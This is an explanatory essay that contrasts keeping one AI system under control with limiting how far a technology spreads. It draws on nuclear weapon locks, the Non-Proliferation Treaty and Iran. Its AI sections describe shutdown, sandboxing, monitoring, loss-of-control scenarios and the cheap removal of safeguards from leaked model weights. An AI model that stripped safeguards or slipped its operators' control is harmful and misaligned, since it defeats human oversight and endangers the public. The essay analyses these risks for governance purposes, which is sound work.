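# Controlling a single system versus halting the spread of a technology

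## Keeping one system under control and keeping a technology from spreading

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as working software. Someone judging how dangerous a model is can ask whether its operator can stop it and whether anyone else can build an equally capable one. Knowing the answer to one question helps little in answering the other.

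OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tightened the rules for its unreleased models in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company halts the process that triggered it. Such a rule affects whether OpenAI can stop the systems it runs, but not what other developers can make. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

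System-level control means using design, locks, monitoring or shutdown to keep a particular system's behaviour and use within limits set by those responsible for it. Technology-level nonproliferation means keeping the number of actors who hold a technology or capability small, whatever any one of them does with it. Both goals are older than AI and apply to nuclear warheads, ciphers and engineered microbes. The people who build and run a system do most of the work of controlling it, while nonproliferation falls more to governments and suppliers, who can restrict access to a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or service that anyone seeking the technology needs. Examples are enriched uranium for bombs and advanced chips for large AI models.

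A perfectly controlled system can still do great harm if its controller wants it to. Writers on AI therefore separate misuse, which is harm done by people using an AI, from loss of control, which is harm done by an AI acting against its operators' intentions. Some use "loss of control" only for the extreme case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one with "no clear path to regaining control". System-level control is the natural remedy for loss of control, and it also helps against outsiders who try to misuse somebody else's system, but it does nothing against an owner with bad intentions.

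### Few holders, no holders and mere users

A holder is an actor who can build, run or use the technology without another's permission. Nonproliferation is an effort to keep the number of holders small, on the assumption that some exist. A halt is stricter because nobody builds the technology, at least for a time. Under nonproliferation, the remaining holders still run systems that can fail, so somebody has to keep those systems under control. A successful halt removes that task for as long as it lasts, but it also prevents whatever good the technology would have done.

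Spread can be horizontal, when more actors gain the technology, or vertical, when existing holders gain more or better versions of it. An agreement that fixes the number of holders at five does not by itself prevent their stockpiles from growing.

Most people who use a powerful AI model do not have a copy of it. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, stay on the developer's computers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for exchanging data between programs. The developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. A million such customers create many chances for misuse without gaining copies of the model, so limiting what they can do is a matter of system-level control.

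The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Everyone who downloads a copy then possesses the model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the risks then spread irreversibly and across borders. A model can also spread further than its developer intended. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and that the model leaked online a week later.

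Even without leaks, the number of organisations that hold a technology tends to rise as it gets cheaper to develop. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 had needed. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller actors, perhaps one day including private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think that rules based on relative ability, which apply to frontier models (the most capable at a given time), may stay workable for longer. Their drawback is that they stop covering a model once it is no longer at the frontier,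 even though it is as capable as before.

### How operators control an AI system

Developers and operators can keep an AI system within limits in several ways. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Developers pursue it mainly through training. Shutdown is the ability to halt a system that acts in unwanted ways. Containment, which engineers often call sandboxing, restricts what a system can reach, for instance by cutting off its internet connection or blocking its access to certain files. Access limits determine who may use a system and for what purpose. They rely heavily on safeguards, which stop a model from giving dangerous help. A safeguard can be built into the model, as when a developer trains it to refuse certain requests, or placed around it, as when a filter screens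 questions and answers.

Many specialists use the word "control" more narrowly. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues use it to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening when needed, and they list alignment separately. Control in this narrow sense and alignment are both part of system-level control in the wider sense, because they concern what one system does.

Not all of these measures still work once someone else has the model. Shutdown, containment and access limits work only if the new holder is willing to apply them. Safeguards trained into a model are copied with its weights, but Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to the weights can remove some of them cheaply. A developer whose model spreads therefore loses most of its control over every copy but its own.

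### The arithmetic of several holders

A short formula shows how the two goals combine. Suppose that each holder of a technology has a chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, by accident or on purpose. The chance that one holder gets through the period safely is 1 − p. If the holders' fortunes are independent of one another, the chance that all N of them get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

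1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance of failure per holder (p) | 3 holders | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

If each holder's risk, p, is 1%, the total risk is about 3% with three holders and about 63% with a hundred. Keeping the total at 3% with a hundred holders would require each to cut its own risk to about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of what it was. System-level control lowers p, and nonproliferation lowers N, the number of holders. While the total risk is small, it is close to N times p, so a tenfold cut in either reduces it by about the same amount. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a catastrophe that has not happened.

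The total risk grows with time, as it does with extra holders. If the 1% is a yearly risk, three holders run it 90 times in 30 years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 60%. Limiting the technology to a few holders therefore delays catastrophe more than it prevents it, unless those holders keep lowering p.

The risk is zero only if N = 0, a complete halt, or p = 0, perfect control, and there is reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee perfect control. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects mathematical results according to which no general procedure can certify that a sufficiently complex AI system will behave as specified in every situation. These are worst-case results, as he grants, and they leave room for guarantees about restricted systems with narrow tasks. He adds that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures once people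 use a system millions of times.

The formula is also too simple in several ways, and they do not all push the answer in the same direction.

Systems that share a flaw do not fail independently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, discusses the concern that AI agents built partly on the same components could share vulnerabilities and ways of failing. Suppose a hundred holders run copies of one model, with a hidden flaw that has a 1% chance of causing them all to fail. The chance of at least one failure is then 1%, compared with 63% if each system had an independent 1% chance of failing. But if the shared flaw does cause a failure, all hundred systems fail together, and nobody has a working one left to respond with. The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Which is worse depends on whether the world can survive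 a single failure and whether it can survive a hundred at once.

Some holders are less careful than others, and one careless holder can account for most of the total risk. If 99 holders each carry a risk of 0.03%, the total risk is about 3%. Adding one holder with a risk of 10% raises it to nearly 13%. Removing half of the careful holders would then lower it only to about 11%, whereas removing the careless one would return it to about 3%. So who holds the technology can matter more than how many do. Having more holders also makes a careless one more likely. Bernardi and colleagues expect developers' decisions about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers grows, with some releasing models that have none.

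The risk also depends on whether holders can defend against one another. Suppose that ten holders each have a 1% chance of failing, but that the others contain four out of five failures before they become catastrophes. The total risk is then about 2%, less than with three holders who cannot help each other. Extra holders add this kind of protection only if the technology favours defence, which may be true of a tool that finds and repairs software faults but is much less likely for a weapon that destroys a city in minutes.

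Finally, p can change with N because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while society gets the benefit, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety.

### Best shots and weakest links

The formula describes situations in which one failure is enough to ruin things for everyone, but in others one success is enough to save everyone. Economists have studied this contrast in their work on public goods, which people can enjoy without helping to pay for them and without leaving less for others. The economist Scott Barrett sets out the main types in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

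With a best-shot good, the amount that everyone receives depends on the party that does the most. Barrett's example is the knowledge of how to make polio vaccine, which came from research funded by an American charity and is now used around the world. With a weakest-link good, the amount depends on the party that does the least. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good because the germ survives as long as a single country fails to eliminate it. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Barrett says in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* that smallpox would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him. Goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, fall between these two types.

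Barrett developed the scheme in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). A table from the book, reprinted by AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, classes securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. It lists nuclear nonproliferation under a separate heading, "mutual restraint", for goods that depend on countries not doing something. The separate heading seems useful because, with p at 1%, a fourth holder raises the total risk from about 3% to about 4%, which is a loss but preserves most of the benefit of restraint. A halt comes closer to a true weakest link, because a single builder ends it.

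Whether a halt is a public good can be disputed. Barrett also counted international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, objected that it was unclear how many people had any opinion on the matter, and that Barrett relied on pessimistic forecasts which innovation might overturn. On this view, the idea of a public good applies to outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial, and people who expect great benefits from a technology will not see its absence that way.

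The type of good also affects how people behave. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, would be rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Someone who slacks on a weakest-link good reduces the amount he receives, but with a best-shot good he can hope that another party will step in. This is limited comfort when the good is safety from a dangerous technology, because a holder who cuts corners may save time and money and may not believe that he is the weak link.

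An argument about AI safety can switch from a best-shot good to a weakest-link good without its author noticing, if it assumes that everyone will use a method once it exists. Discovering a reliable way to align AI systems is a best-shot good, because one laboratory's discovery is enough if the laboratory shares it. Applying the method is a weakest-link good wherever one unaligned system could cause a catastrophe, because then everyone who has such a system must apply it. In that case, solving the technical problem doesn't by itself make the world safe. AI Impacts treated control and restraint separately, classing the technical problem of controlling a superintelligent AI, taken in isolation, as a single best effort, and restraint among states that might try to seize the benefits for themselves as mutual restraint.

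### Sliding from one goal to the other

That change of type is one form of a more general fault, here called a slide, in which an argument moves from a premise about one of the two goals to a conclusion about the other without a premise connecting them. A slide can go in either direction, as two invented cases show.

Evidence that one developer can control its AI system does not show that others can control theirs. Suppose the director of an AI laboratory tells a parliamentary committee that her company's model has obeyed every shutdown order in ten thousand tests, so the country need not worry about who else is building such models. The tests are evidence about p for her company only. Her conclusion also requires that other developers will use the same methods equally well, or that her company can protect the public from those who do not. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not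 guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's safety policy, notes that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

In the opposite direction, a minister announces that export rules have kept advanced chips away from all but three companies, and that the most powerful AI models are therefore under control. The rules are evidence about N, but they don't show that any of the three companies can stop its own model. If p is 1%, the combined risk is still about 3%. The minister would need a further premise about the companies' competence and intentions.

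An argument that makes this slide is missing a premise, but its conclusion may still be true. The laboratory's rivals might be just as careful as it is, and the three companies might be excellent at control. The right response is to ask for the premise and the evidence behind it.

### Resilience, and four questions for any case

A third approach leaves N and p unchanged but reduces the harm from each failure by building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm from a technology that has already spread. Barrett expected governments to favor this approach to bioterrorism. Since no country can rely on all the others to stop an attack, each is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. In AI, the Singapore document made resilience a separate branch of safety research in 2026, after a growing number of incidents had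 shown that prevention alone was not enough.

An argument for resilience can be sound even where control and nonproliferation have both failed, so it needs to stay distinct from arguments for either. Four questions then help to sort out any particular case, from a lock on a warhead to an AI model that anyone can download:

- Which systems did someone try to control, and by what means?
- Which technology or capability did someone try to keep from spreading, and to whom?
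- How well did each effort work?
- Did success at one goal help the other or hurt it?

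## Locks on nuclear weapons and whether to share them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination, according to the Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*. A PAL is almost purely a control on a single system, since it determines who can fire one particular weapon and has no direct effect on how many countries have such weapons. But it may affect that number indirectly. If locks make a government willing to station weapons on an ally's soil, the ally may see less need to build its own. A government with good locks must also decide whether to give them to its rivals, whose weapons endanger it too.

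### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and must never detonate at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". Its two halves conflict, because a device that stops an unauthorised person from firing a weapon might also stop an authorised person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, argued around 1960 that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The political scientist Peter Feaver built *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, around this dilemma.

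According to the Department of Defense, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Designers meet these limits with separate safety devices, including parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon inoperable. Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that guard against deliberate misuse. That risk is harder to express as a probability because a person who wants to fire a weapon can look for a way round the lock.

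The earliest locks were simple. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described the available equipment in a May 1962 paper attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Most bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset numerical code. Some bombs could not easily take one, so technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the crew had to insert before the bomb would work. The plugs would stay in safes designed to destroy their contents if necessary.

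In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) reconstructs the later development of these locks from public records. Newer PALs contain a microprocessor and use codes of 6 or 12 digits. Different codes arm different groups of weapons, and too many wrong entries permanently disable a weapon. The locks' internal design is secret, but Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, infers that a PAL interrupts something every detonation needs, perhaps the high-voltage supply to the detonators. Early models could be bypassed with difficulty, but the newest apparently cannot.

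A lock gives control only to the people who have the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, and that this would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. Something similar seems to have happened with missiles based in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried that crews might lack the codes in an emergency. By his account, launch checklists included a step to confirm the zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. That does not contradict Blair, who described only how the Air Force had set the locks.

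### Kennedy's order and the weapons in Europe

Under President Eisenhower the United States shared nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, on the understanding that only the American president could release them for use. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. Sandia National Laboratories developed a lock for such weapons, the permissive action link (PAL). Its documentary *Always/Never* presents the PAL as a practical way to give the new Kennedy administration the greater assurance of presidential control it wanted.

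Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. American officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon", and Kennedy wondered whether the existing arrangements complied with American law.

Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

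- stopping a psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force

He thought existing measures already protected in part against the lone psychotic. No lock could fully defeat a forcible seizure until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when tampered with. The available equipment would give more protection against individuals and would "certainly deter" troops from unauthorised use.

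He then set out five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would cost about $3 million. The widest covered every weapon sent to NATO's forces in Europe, including those of American units. It would cost about $23 million and last until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June 1962.

Installing permissive action links (PALs) on American nuclear weapons took far longer than planned. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) put the programme ahead of almost everything else, yet Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974. In 1981 half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

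There is reasonable evidence that locks made Americans more willing to station weapons abroad. The armed forces had opposed PALs, partly because they resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted and partly because they feared the locks would fail. Bellovin says the generals changed their minds when they saw that locks would let them place short-range weapons near the front without the risk of Soviet troops capturing and using them. Kennedy's suspension of shipments suggests that control mattered to him as well.

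But the order of events weakens the claim. According to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), Kennedy had already decided by 1 May 1962 to resume sending weapons for allied forces, five weeks before he ordered the locks. The locks were in development by then, so the prospect of them may have reassured him. But Bundy and a senior defence official also agreed with the committee that Washington had made a strong commitment to supply warheads when it sold allies the delivery systems. Officials expected to have roughly 1,580 warheads in place for allied forces by July, long before technicians could have fitted locks to them all. The locks also seem to have removed an obstacle in Washington more than in Europe, since the host countries had not asked for them. The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* recounts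 that the Italian and West German governments accepted American weapons in the 1950s without objecting, or even asking when and how they might be used.

There is much less evidence for the further claim that locks reduced allies' wish for their own bombs. A PAL strengthens American control and weakens the host's, so it offers nothing to a government that wants control for itself. France, for example, would not let the United States deploy nuclear weapons on French territory unless France had primary control of them, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the nuclear-sharing debates of 1960. France tested its first bomb that year.

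West Germany and Italy never built a bomb, but the locks may not be the reason. American troops on their soil, an American promise of defence, pressure from Washington and, later, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons could each explain their restraint. To credit the locks, a historian would need evidence that a government gave up a weapons plan because the American bombs on its territory had PALs, not just because the bombs were there.

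### When the United States shared and when it refused

An unauthorised launch by a rival would also be a disaster for the target, so the United States had a selfish reason to help its enemies secure their weapons, but it did so only some of the time. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain this pattern in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which compares four cases where American officials considered sharing methods for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure.

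His explanation starts from the complexity of the technology. A government can share a basic method in a speech or a short document, but a complex method also involves tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Experts from both sides therefore have to work together at length, and they will do so only if they have some trust that the other side is not there to spy or sabotage.

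The United States shared only basic information about the locks with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, spoke publicly about American safeguards, including the locks, at an arms control conference in Michigan. Cold War distrust was not a major barrier to sharing the idea of requiring a crew to enter a code before using its weapon, because the idea revealed little about how to build a warhead and Soviet engineers could design their own lock.

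By the 1990s American locks sat deep inside the weapon and were hard to explain without also explaining the warhead. In Ding's China case, which runs from 1990 to 1999, China asked for help and the Clinton administration refused because it feared giving away too much about American designs. But the two countries had begun cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, as Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). From 1994 weapons scientists also met to work on storing and monitoring nuclear material, but those exchanges ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

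Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might get one. Even so, the United States withheld its locks throughout the period that Ding studied, 1998 to 2003. Officials cited legal limits, and Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Washington spent about $100 million over several years on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for guards. American officials came to believe that Pakistan had developed its own coded lock.

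The United States did share complex methods with Russia from 1994 to 2007. American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on storing and tracking warheads and nuclear material. Scientists from the two countries had already worked together in 1988, when teams measured each other's nuclear tests. In Ding's account, relationships of this kind explain why the United States shared these methods with Russia.

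The comparison between China and Russia matters most. Both cases fall largely in the 1990s, both involved complex technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear powers, so neither complexity nor the law can explain why Washington helped Russia and refused China. Trust can explain the difference, but so can Russia's greater need for help. Russia had inherited many thousands of warheads and a collapsing economy, and the danger of theft was far greater there than in China. It is also hard to say whether trust or cooperation came first, since scientists come to trust each other by working together, and governments that already trust each other let their scientists do so.

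Ding's study covers four cases with one supplier, so it shows that his mechanism is plausible and fits the record, but not how often it would hold elsewhere. American dealings with France suggest there are options between sharing and refusing. In the early 1970s French scientists briefed American colleagues on their work on locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. Officials called this "negative guidance". It let the Americans help without handing over a design, but France was an ally, and the method might not have worked with an enemy.

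Sharing a method also does not guarantee that the recipient will use it. Bellovin reports that the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and that the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Their system required the army, the KGB and a political officer all to take part. If that is right, the openness of 1961 to 1963 did not persuade Moscow to rely on American-style locks. Ding's cases are better evidence of when governments share than of how much sharing improves safety.

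### Two objections and Harold Agnew's answer

Helping a new nuclear state lock its weapons may lower the risk from that state, but it might also look like approval and could lead more states to build weapons. Other governments considering a bomb would see Washington condemn a newcomer and then send engineers, and they might expect the same treatment. Feaver and Emerson Niou's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996) compares assistance with condemnation and military attack as responses to a state that is acquiring nuclear weapons.

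Feaver also warned that locks might lead the recipient to keep its weapons more ready for use. A government that does not fully trust its officers may store warheads apart from their missiles. Once the warheads have locks, it can mount them on the missiles, move them closer to the border and hand them to field commanders. American policymakers feared this might happen in Pakistan, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the history of PALs to AI.

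Invented numbers can make the objection more exact. Suppose the risk of unauthorised use is proportional to the number of weapons a country keeps ready to fire. If a lock cuts the risk from each ready weapon to a tenth, and the country responds by keeping three times as many ready, the total risk falls to three-tenths of what it was. If the lock only halves the risk from each weapon, the same response raises the total by half. So sharing reduces this risk only when the lock cuts the risk per weapon by a larger factor than the number of ready weapons grows. Even then, keeping weapons ready to fire leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a PAL can't stop a launch that a president orders by mistake.

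Agnew, who had toured the NATO bases in 1960 and later became director of Los Alamos, thought the United States should help anyway. In 2007 he said the most important thing, whether in India, Pakistan, China or Iran, was to make sure nobody could use a weapon without proper authority.

This argument answers the worry about approval well when a country already has the bomb, because refusing to help will not disarm it. The argument is weaker for countries still deciding whether to build one. But governments seek nuclear weapons for security or prestige, and the prospect of American advice on locks is unlikely to change many minds.

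Agnew's argument is weaker against Feaver's point, since a country can prevent all unauthorised use and still be more dangerous because of what it authorises. Choosing a different kind of help may be a better answer. The equipment and training that Pakistan received made its weapons harder to steal without making it much safer to keep them assembled and near the front. Where a lock would encourage higher readiness, help with guarding and storage looks like the better choice, though it gives less protection against an officer who already has a weapon.

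### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency who later led the research organisation RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". A literal version would prevent anyone from running a dangerous model without authorisation. This is harder to do for software than for a warhead, because someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and experiment on the copies until the safeguards are gone, while someone who steals a bomb has only one to work on, with the lock deep inside it.

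The more common use of the analogy concerns rivals. In its *Final Report* (2021), the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, of which Matheny was a member, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. It also recommended talks with both countries about how AI might make a crisis more dangerous. Neither the commitments nor the talks require anyone to hand over technology. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

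Sharing technical methods is harder, because many techniques that make AI safer also make it more capable, whereas a PAL does not increase a bomb's explosive power. RAND gives three examples from AI where safety benefits are harder to separate from other effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil whatever values the raters hold, including the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but help developers who have few advanced chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls. When a safety technique has such side effects, sharing it contributes to vertical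 spread.

RAND also applies Feaver's argument about readiness to AI. More controllable AI is more attractive for military use, so a rival might install systems that are somewhat safer but still unreliable in places where a failure could start a war. RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers will soon discover most of these techniques themselves, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. During those months, however, the rival runs less safe systems. Whether to share therefore depends on whether a rival with better AI is more dangerous than one with less reliable AI, and the nuclear cases cannot settle that question.

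RAND prefers to begin with subjects that reveal few technical secrets, such as procedures for managing risk, agreed "red lines" that mark dangerous abilities or behaviour, and incident reporting. The United States might learn more from China about incident reporting than it would share, because all three Chinese regulations on AI systems in force when RAND wrote required some form of it.

RAND also wants contact to start early. It argues that prior engagement helped cooperation with Moscow and that the lack of it hampered cooperation with China and Pakistan. Such contact is easy to lose. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026,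 in an unofficial dialogue that NTI helped to run.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger of cooperating varies from one field of safety research to another. For each field, they ask how far cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner openings to do harm. They find two fields promising, shared protocols (common procedures for safety work) and verification mechanisms (which let one party check what another is doing with its AI).

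The choice of protocols agrees with RAND's advice. Verification is a bolder suggestion because it is technical, but a rival gains little by learning how to build a tool that checks on both sides, and each side has a reason to want it to work. It is hard to design a tool that convinces a suspicious rival without exposing the secrets of the system it inspects. American and Russian weapons scientists faced much the same problem with warheads. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, experts will have to solve this problem together over years, so a government that waits for a crisis before letting them meet will be too late.

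## The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, nine months after he ordered locks for the American weapons in NATO's European forces, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. As of December 2026, only nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the main agreement for limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons.

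Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, describes it in the magazine Asterisk. McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow, because the cost might fall by 50 to 80 per cent. Four of the eight built weapons, China and Israel by 1973 and India and South Africa later. The wider spread he thought possible did not happen. After India's first test in 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

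The forecasters had assumed that technology was the main obstacle. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so. In Robichaud's view, most governments that could have built one weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. About two dozen still keep some of the necessary technology as a hedge. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but more could build them without anyone's permission.

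### The bargain of 1968

Governments began signing the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Five members count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). They are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else. The other members promise not to acquire any. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear energy and can expect help with it, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

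The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each declares its nuclear material and plants, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers and review camera footage to check that no material is missing. This resembles system-level control, since the inspectors watch how a government uses particular plants. If this works, civil nuclear technology can spread without increasing the number of nuclear-armed states. But inspectors can only report a violation, not stop it, and under the basic agreement they see only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a secret weapons programme. The IAEA then wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access, but it applies only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it.

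Robichaud describes the treaty in its early years as "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out at first. India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, alarmed the exporting countries. They agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment to sell only under inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on sensitive exports.

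Much of the pressure against building nuclear weapons came from outside the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies that went without them, which gave those allies another way to stay secure, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Governments that tried to build the weapons anyway risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

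None of this did much to limit vertical spread, the growth of existing nuclear arsenals. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, has now expired. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every few years. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together at that year's conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

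### Iran and the strain on inspections

Iran belongs to the treaty and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking the country again on 28 February 2026. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

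What happened to the uranium matters more than the state of the buildings. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) gives the IAEA's figure for Iran's stockpile as 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and about 90% of weapons-grade material. Most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, when there is far more unwanted material to remove. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 60% takes more than 95% of the work needed to reach 90%. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said that the stockpile would be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for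 17 months.

The formal response has been slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025. The statute requires the board to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, but according to a statement published by the UK government (2026), the board repeatedly held back to give Iran more time. It voted to report Iran in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. AFP (2026) described the step as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Iran says that talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the American president threatens to attack it. On 23 November the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that, according to an Iranian parliamentarian, bills for leaving the treaty were ready and awaited a decision by the country's leadership.

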